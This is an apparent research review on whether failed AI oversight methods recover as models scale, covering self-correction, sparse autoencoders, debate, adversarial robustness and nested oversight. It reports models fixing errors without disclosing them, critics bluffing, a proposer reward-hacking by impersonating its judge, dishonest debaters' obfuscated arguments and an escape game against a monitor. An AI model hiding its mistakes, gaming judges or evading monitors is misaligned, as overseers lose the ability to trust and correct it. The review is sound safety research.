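It is hard to tell whether the 2023 result still holds for models without training in self-correction, because developers seldom disclose enough about training to show which models those are. Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse when it revised its answers, although it was newer than any model in the 2023 study. But the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, without special training, gained three points on programming problems. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models not trained for reasoning could recover from errors that experimenters inserted into their working. Recovering from an inserted error may be easier than noticing a mistake caused by the model's own misunderstanding.

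The null result now applies to fewer cases. Models can correct some of their reasoning without help, particularly when answers are easy to check or when training has rewarded correction. Simply asking a model to reconsider is still unreliable. Calling the old result expired would go too far, because the clearest reversal came from changing the training, and the newer models' clearest successes came on a different task.

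### Correcting a mistake and reporting it

A supervisor needs to know what was wrong with an answer, but a model can correct a mistake without mentioning it. One example from SCoRe asks for the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The model first reduces 192 to a remainder of 1, then gives the correct remainder, 3, on its second attempt without mentioning the error. SCoRe's reward depends only on whether the answers are right, so explaining the error would not have increased the reward.

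Models can also correct errors they fail to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, apparently by solving the problems again. A supervisor who relied on that model to say whether its answers were right would have missed about 90% of its errors.

Saunders and colleagues looked for a similar gap in 2022. They had each model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's own score for how likely each summary was to contain a flaw or its written critiques. People judged how serious the criticisms were. The scores picked better summaries than the critiques did, so the model had information about quality that its critiques did not convey. This gap was about the same at every model size. It may not mean that the critiques left out known flaws, since the scores could reflect clues such as writing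 style that don't amount to a specific flaw. On addition problems and a reading test, the critiques did better than the scores.

CriticGPT is better evidence about reporting, because its training rewarded critiques that people found useful. It reviewed ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

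CriticGPT reviewed another model's work, and its training reward did not depend on whether the answer passed. None of these experiments deliberately gave a model a reason to hide its own mistakes. A model that benefits from an error, for example because a faulty program passes a weak test, might find the error and not report it. Rewards can also lead a critic to report errors that don't exist. In the mathematics experiments, critics rewarded for winning attacked correct solutions.

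## Have larger models or better training rescued interpretability methods?

A supervisor who can't rely on a model to report its own mistakes might look for signs of them in its activations. Several methods for doing this have failed to beat simple baselines, and here too a defender can blame the models rather than the methods. But the argument has to differ from the one for debate. A stronger debater helps the judge by arguing better, whereas researchers studying a model from outside have only its activations, which may become easier or harder to interpret as models improve.

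Other methods use a capable language model to write the explanations, so their results should improve as that model improves.

### Larger vision models were no easier to read

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find larger image classifiers easier to understand. Scale could help in two ways. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. Larger models also have more units, the small detectors that make up a network, so they may have less need for superposition, where one unit responds to several unrelated things. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) mentions the opposite hypothesis, that superposition gets worse in larger models because they store more features.

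The nine networks in the study ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of one million. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

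Participants were right about 80% of the time with every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks classified images with about 60% to 85% accuracy, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand. The newest designs were slightly harder to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in this test. Participants could pick the right image by working out what the unit did not respond to, without understanding what it did respond to. To measure the problem, the team replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The 2023 study had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Measured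 against these baselines, Colin and colleagues calculated, ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its own, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above.

They replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. In the first, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. Clicks were scored on a scale where 50 is an area of average activation and 100 is the most active spot. In the second, participants described the feature in their own words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses on six newer networks. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained without such labels.

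| Network | Training | Location score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 |

On both tasks, all four foundation models were less interpretable than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark they tested, although with six networks they could have missed a moderate one. Networks were easier to understand when their features responded to small, well-defined parts of an image. DINOv3's training encourages such features, which may be why it scored well above DINOv2 on interpretability.

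The 2023 null result therefore held under a better test and in newer models. These networks are still small by current standards, and a trend in vision models may not hold for language models. But the results don't support the idea that scale alone makes features readable.

Designing a model to be interpretable may work better. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), researchers added a concept module to two kinds of language model and trained versions across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. All four of their interpretability measures improved with scale. However, the paper defines those measures itself, and the result applies only to models with the added module, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine an ordinary model.

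### How a sparse autoencoder works

For ordinary language models, many researchers put their hopes in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept corresponding to a direction in activation space rather than to its own neuron. An SAE is a second, much simpler network meant to recover those directions.

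1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations x at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word).
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of feature values, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where the function f helps to set most of the values to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the few features that remain, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature.
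4. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

5. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives the feature a label.

The first term of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature values, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest values. One recent experiment used a dictionary of 73,728 features to describe a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, which has 2,304 activations per token. The experimenters allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time.

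Researchers can use a labeled feature to detect a concept by checking whether the feature is active, or to steer the model by raising the feature's value. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

The SAE's training loss has no term for matching concepts that people would recognise. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes two problems that can result. A feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover, as when a feature for numbers no longer responds to dates once a feature for dates exists. This can lower the loss because one active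 feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. The SAE can build the general number direction into the date feature, switch the number feature off for dates, and reconstruct the activations just as well. An auditor who relied on the number feature would then miss every date.

### Two null results from 2025

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help detect concepts. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's activations. The baseline probes used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly, while the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two answers.

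The team then imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. An SAE is useful if adding SAE probes to the options improves performance on those new examples. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes would have slightly lowered average performance.

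SAEs had a better chance of helping when data were poor. If features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The experimenters cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or mislabelled up to half of the examples at random. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. They also generalised worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French.

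Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest this came from using a single dataset or a weak baseline. In their first comparison, SAE probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. They won 19.6% of the time when they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. This fell to 8.7% against a baseline that could also use the whole text. In a blog post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

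At about the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

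An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

The baseline in this experiment was so good that SAEs could at best have matched it. They might do better on a harder task, but that wouldn't explain why they did worse on this one. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used an SAE feature for question marks to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this clue before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned it.

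The two studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they aren't fully independent. But *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a third study with similar results. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and found four simpler methods that detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the SAE for making the model write about a chosen concept.

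Weak language models probably don't explain these failures. The linear probe and the SAE used activations from the same model, and the probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly. So the model represented the information, but the SAE failed to isolate it. A stronger model might represent more concepts, but the SAE would still have to separate them.

### Were the SAEs finding anything?

No one has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect measures, such as how well they rebuild activations or how easily someone can label their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) examined whether a good score on these measures shows that an SAE has found real features.

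They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four types found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. This is discouraging for auditors, because the concepts that matter most may be rare.

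The team then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with limits on what they could learn. Some had to keep each decoder direction close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These did almost as well as unrestricted SAEs. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted SAEs, and scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

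These SAEs could still learn a good deal under the restriction. A direction that has to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that starting point, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the decoder stayed completely random, the variance reproduced fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6. Even then, accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature was 0.70 in one comparison, as high as for a fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

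Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. Chanin (2026) reached a similar conclusion about SAEBench, the standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. On two of its tests, scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Other tests were too noisy to rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each, and on many tests a different variant scored best for each starting point.

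The noise also affects the comparison with random features. Chanin estimates that two single runs of SAEBench's original one-feature detection test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference means much. In Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison on that test, trained SAEs scored 0.72 and restricted ones 0.69. This 0.03 gap is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because such a noisy test could miss a real difference of that size.

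The test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable in Chanin's audit. This makes their null result harder to dismiss as poor measurement, although Chanin examined how well the test compares SAEs with one another, not with simpler probes.

### Larger dictionaries and better training

Larger SAE dictionaries have not reversed the null results or limited them to certain tasks. The argument for larger dictionaries is that a model may use millions of concepts, and an SAE with 16,000 features can't give each its own. Kantamneni and colleagues tried dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, and size made little difference to detection. Martin-Linares and Ling report that larger SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, but their performance on practical tasks often levels off or gets worse. Splitting and absorption may be the reason, since both have more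 opportunities to occur in a larger dictionary.

Better training has helped more. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found that newer designs were slightly better at detection, though the trend was not statistically significant. The newest was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries. For example, the first few hundred features have to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. This forces the early features to stay general and prevents later ones from replacing them. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this design greatly reduces splitting and absorption, and its performance holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows.

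Martin-Linares and Ling trained Matryoshka SAEs in seven cycles, each time keeping the features that contributed most to the language model's predictions. A core of 197 features survived the last two selections, and SAEs built around it improved on several SAEBench measures. Those tests separate similar Matryoshka SAEs poorly, so at least some of the improvement may be noise. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the three types that found fewer than a tenth of the directions in the artificial data.

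Better training has therefore fixed specific faults in SAEs but has not changed the main finding that simpler methods detect a known concept at least as well as SAEs do. Changing how people use SAEs may help more. Peng and colleagues see increasingly positive results from such changes. They cite Arad and colleagues, who claim in their title that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features, and other work that used SAEs to remove concepts from image generators. None of these improvements required a stronger language model.

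### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that the failures come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model more flattering. They argue that SAEs succeed when the researcher is looking for a concept but cannot name it in advance.

There is a good explanation for the failures. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe trained on the originals has more to work with. Someone who wants a model to write about a bridge can ask it to, because developers train models to follow instructions. These advantages of probes and prompting are unlikely to shrink as models get stronger.

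Their main example of success comes from a study led by Rajiv Movva, also one of the position paper's two lead authors. The researchers wanted to find out what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a particular topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic modelling, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

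The other example is Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhymes. After the model finished the first line of a couplet, a feature for the word "rabbit" was active, and the second line ended with that word. The model seemed to have planned its rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers confirmed this by changing the activations and observing the effect on the text.

In both cases a wrong label did limited damage because the researchers could check it afterwards without the SAE. For example, to test whether a headline topic attracts clicks, someone can mark which headlines mention it and count the clicks. Detection has no such later check, so when a feature misses a case, the detector misses it too.

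The distinction doesn't fit all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find an unexpected flaw in a dataset, which is a search for an unknown concept. The task was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, and a feature that responded to punctuation could do this surprisingly well. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. But the researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by looking at which of 2.8 million tokens activated it most.

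Smith and colleagues give SAEs more credit. They think that with only linear probes, they might never have noticed the question marks in their harmless prompts unless they had read the prompts by hand. They also concede that a simpler search might have worked. Together, these cases suggest that SAEs make discovery more convenient and sometimes better, but not that discovery requires them.

Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction after seeing which tasks had succeeded, so it needs testing on new ones. If it holds up, the null result applies only to known concepts. The method would still have a role in oversight, because an auditor may not know which bad behaviour to look for. Current evidence favours a linear probe for monitoring a danger that someone has already described, such as harmful requests.

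### When a model writes the explanation

An SAE can have a million features, far more than people could label by hand. Most projects therefore use a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain neurons in the much older GPT-2. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and describes what the first group has in common. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and the description scores well if the predictions match the feature's real activity.

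When a weak language model was used to describe features, a null result may well not hold with a stronger one. Language models have become better at summarising what a set of texts has in common, and researchers can measure that skill separately. *FADE* (2025) tested feature descriptions in several ways and found that more capable models did better on nearly every measure, as did models that were shown more examples. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, often failed because it didn't follow the required format.

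Even a better explainer can't write a short, accurate description of a feature that responds to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues found that more capable models wrote better explanations, but that the method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Progress therefore depends on whether explainers improve faster than the models they explain become harder to describe. *FADE* similarly reports that features from larger SAEs got lower scores. It suggests this is because the features are narrower, so a slightly inaccurate description may no longer activate them at all.

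A feature can also score well when its label is plausible but false. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, one feature identified Italian topics almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, but GPT-4o had labelled it as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the labels for Italy would have missed it.

Part of the problem is that the usual test is too easy. Korznikov and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to tell 50 texts that activated a feature from 50 random ones that didn't. A vague or partly wrong label can be enough for that, much as participants in the vision study could succeed by elimination. SAEs restricted to near-random directions scored 0.88 on this test, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A label can also fit the test texts but not others. For example, "mentions of living rooms" describes the English texts well, but the feature doesn't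 activate on French mentions of living rooms.

Average scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do nearly all of the reconstruction of the activations. The SAE's average score would be excellent because word pairs are easy to label. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often, which would expose the problem.

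People make the same kind of mistake. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants felt most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 ranked last in the location test, and their descriptions of its features agreed the least.

A more capable explainer should write fewer false labels, but the false ones may be more convincing, so its labels still need tests that don't depend on how reasonable they sound. Two such tests are changing the feature and observing the model's behaviour, and trying the label on texts from a different source.

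Some researchers train models to answer questions about activations in plain language, or ask a model about its own activations. Again, it is hard to know whether the answers are true. In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic avoided this problem by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to Claude models and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. The most capable models did best, as expected if the method depends on the model's ability, but even they usually failed to detect it. A model that passed this test every time could still give a false account of its ordinary reasoning, where experimenters don't know the right answer in advance.

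## Which failures persisted, and which successes faded, as models grew?

Well-known reversals make early failures look more temporary than they are. When a method fails on one generation of models and works on the next, someone usually writes a paper about it. A second failure attracts less interest, and often nobody retests the method at all. If ten oversight methods fail on a weak model and two of them work on a stronger one, a reader who hears only about those two will think early failures always reverse, when the true rate is one in five.

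People also keep citing positive results long after the models tested have been replaced, and nobody makes it a priority to check whether those results still hold. To judge how far to trust the explanation that a method failed because the model was too weak, we need to look at failures that persisted as models grew and successes that didn't.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious lasting problem for debate appeared in experiments with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. Each debater supported an answer with several smaller claims. The debate then moved to one of those claims, which the debaters broke down in turn, until they reached something the judge could decide directly. This was meant to let a judge settle a very large argument by following a single path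 through it, because the honest debater would steer the debate to the flaw.

Dishonest debaters found many loopholes in the rules, and the team closed most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. The team fixed this by saving a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that some step must therefore be false, but neither knows which one.

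Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater arguing that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and make two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without knowing more about the factors.

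The honest debater can argue instead that a reliable test shows the number isn't prime, and give a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater then replies that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. The two positions look much the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof should be much easier to find than a factor. They found no such way to tell the arguments apart on the physics questions.

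Their recipe for building an obfuscated argument requires no special insight:

1. Take the answer to be defended, and find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Check that the claim would support the answer and is the kind of thing an honest debater might say.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
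4. Repeat many times.

Each claim looks reasonable, and a dishonest debater who can assume enough of them can defend nearly anything.

Checking a few steps at random seldom helps. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. Asking the debaters how confident they are doesn't help much either, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. Small differences in confidence matter over many steps. Thirty independent steps that are each 99% likely have a 74% chance of all being true, but if each is 96% likely, the chance is only 29%, so a judge would have to tell 99% from 96% reliably and repeatedly.

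### Why stronger debaters may not help

The original theory of debate assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. On that assumption, a judge with modest resources can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need limited memory but may take a very long time to solve. An honest debater with unlimited computing power would factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim.

The guarantee covers far less when debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. Barnes and Christiano say that if debaters can do only efficient computation, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to check efficiently. The debaters could just write out a proof that short.

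A stronger debater would find flaws that today's models miss, so any particular obfuscated argument may stop working. But the opponent is usually a copy of the same model, so the opponent improves just as much and can build a longer argument or break the question into harder pieces. Obfuscated arguments may therefore remain a problem at every level of capability, though the specific arguments that work will depend on the debaters' capability.

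Greater capability could even make matters worse. Experts often know an answer through experience but can't turn that knowledge into steps a layperson could check. If stronger models acquire more knowledge of this kind, they will have more answers that they can't defend in a debate. The honest debater's intuitions may also not help it find the flaw in an argument that uses quite different reasoning.

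There is little evidence on whether current models produce obfuscated arguments. Irving, one of debate's inventors, says later oversight experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so the positive results described earlier do little to rule it out. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might find such strategies, and Elasky and colleagues say the theory doesn't directly apply to their short exchanges about a visible solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. This failure has persisted partly because it is hard to fix and partly because researchers have seldom tested for it.

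### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to solve the problem by changing the rules so that the honest opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

1. A prover answers the question, and an estimator says how likely the proposed claim is to be true.
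2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round the prover receives

reward = ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (v − p)

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and a is −1 if the prover called it too high, +1 if too low and 0 if about right. The value v is 1 if the claim comes out true when the answers to the subclaims are drawn at random from the estimator's own probabilities, and 0 if it comes out false. In the final round, v is the human judgement. The number k counts the rounds still to come, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is, so later rounds carry more weight.

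The prover therefore gains only by finding an inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities. If the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, a prover that chose "too low" gains 0.5 on average, before weighting.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, the honest debater must choose one to challenge and has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. If the false subclaim splits into ten in the same way, for three rounds in total, the chance of reaching the flaw is one in 1,000. Under the new rules, the estimator can say that one of the ten is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the main claim. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, about which the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover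 does the same in the next round, the error falls to 0.01.

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest provers. With d rounds of subclaims, an honest prover whose argument meets certain conditions can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover that is always wrong can therefore earn no more than η.

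The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, an argument with thirty steps that all have to be true has a ρ of 30, because each step could fail on a different occasion. With three rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and 1/810,000 for a ρ of 30.

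So the guarantee is weakest for long chains of reasoning, which are the arguments Barnes and Christiano were most worried about. The protocol can reject a correct long argument because it can't distinguish that argument from an incorrect one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this erring on the side of caution, and argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend on many imprecise judgements all being right.

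The honest prover must also know the answer to every subclaim, which excludes an expert who is right by intuition but can't justify each step. Irving explains that stability alone would not be enough. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem to have plenty of independent evidence for its answer, but the rewritten version may consist of claims that no debater can answer.

The computation the estimator needs is "comparable" to the prover's only in the sense used in complexity theory, and the estimator's size may grow in proportion to 1/η². For a ρ of 4, three rounds and a guarantee that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly, η has to be about 0.00004, which makes 1/η² about 655 million. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound by at least eight. These are upper limits and the protocol may need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it is practical to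 run.

The theorem has needed correction. A footnote in the July 2026 revision says that an earlier version had an error in the main result because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The guarantee in the earlier version was therefore unproven, for a reason unrelated to any change in the models.

If prover-estimator debate works in practice, that would show that a new protocol succeeded, not that Barnes and Christiano's debaters had been too weak.

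### Rebuttals that change few verdicts

In a less dramatic failure, rebuttals did little to help the judges of debates. Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected rebuttals to be one of the main reasons debate would work, since a judge should find it easier to recognise a flaw that someone points out than to find it alone. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals written by people. Rebuttals written by trained models did little better two years later.

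In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, debate had a nine-point advantage over consultancy. At most two of those points can come from debaters answering each other, and the team thinks training against an opponent may account for those. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, gained four of the nine points. The judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side, where neither debater could respond to the other, as after debates with two.

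Elasky and colleagues got the same result in 2026 with much stronger models and different tasks. On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when they removed every speech after the critic's opening statement. Debate didn't help on the other two pairings, although rebuttals made the judge more likely to do some checking of its own. For gpt-oss, 31% of correct verdicts showed signs of checking with rebuttals and 16% without. For the smallest Qwen judge, the shares were 53% and 25%.

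The exception is the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, where a rebuttal helped after they weakened the judge. Preliminary runs with their normal judge showed no advantage from a rebuttal.

The results probably differed because the critics lied more often in the training experiment. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment weren't trained to persuade, and when they were wrong, it was mostly because they had accepted a bad solution, which gave the proposer no reason to rebut them. In the training experiment, the critic facing the weakened judge routinely bluffed, and the proposer could expose the bluffs. The proposer's rebuttals had faults too, including text in capitals and accusations against the critic, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after reading them.

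The null result on rebuttals therefore persisted despite a large increase in capability. Changing the judge and the training narrowed it, and in this case a weaker model made the method work. Rebuttals may matter more in future if debaters become harder for their judges to check, but that depends on the gap between debaters and judges, not just on the debaters.

### Size without practice

A judge also has to resist deliberate attempts to fool it, and greater size alone may do little to help. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a 2024 study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested models from the Pythia family, which share a similar design and the same training data but differ in size. The researchers fine-tuned the models for four simple tasks, such as detecting spam and telling whether a film review was positive. They then added ten tokens to the end of each text to try to make the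 model answer incorrectly. One attack repeatedly tried random tokens. A stronger attack, GCG, used the model's own gradients to improve the tokens one at a time.

Larger models were somewhat harder to fool, but the trend was weak. On the spam task, models improved little between 100 million and one billion parameters. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed or the exact point at which pre-training stopped, could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

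The results were much clearer after *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from examples that have fooled it. Training began with 2,000 ordinary texts, and each round added 200 attacked ones. Larger models learned to resist the attacks in fewer rounds and ended up more robust. They also coped better with attacks they had not seen. Models trained on a short version of GCG were tested on film reviews against a version three times as long. Its success rate against the larger models fell to 50% after three rounds of training and below 20% after ten, while against smaller models it was still around 50% after ten. Training on random tokens also gave some protection against GCG, but only in the larger models.

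So it is fair to say that small models had understated the benefits of adversarial training, but the results don't support the same claim about scale alone. The comparison slightly favors the large models, because each round of training takes more computation for them, and the small ones might have caught up with the same total computation. The models were also small classifiers facing one kind of attack, with adversarial training tested only up to about a billion parameters, so the results don't show how robust a frontier model is.

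The study cites earlier work showing that even AI systems with superhuman skill can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It also points out that training one model on another's scores creates the same kind of pressure as an attack. A developer who switches to a larger judge without training it on attempts to deceive it may therefore gain less protection than expected.

### Oversight that works until the gap grows

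Successes can fade during a single training run. In the mathematics experiments, the judge's verdicts were a useful reward until the proposer learned to impersonate the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler remedies besides debate. Showing the judge two solutions to compare made the reward hacking start sooner, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When solutions had to be in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A brief test at the start of training would have missed all these declines.

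Successes may also fade as the supervised model outgrows its supervisor. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly this happens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy who eliminates one of them each night.
- In Debate, a judge who can't see the source material decides which of two debaters is right.
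- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model narrates what happens and decides who won.

The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an adversary. They plotted these against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking they used as a rough measure of general ability. Lines fitted to these plots give the overseer's chance of winning for any difference in general ability.

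They also considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the separate chances:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

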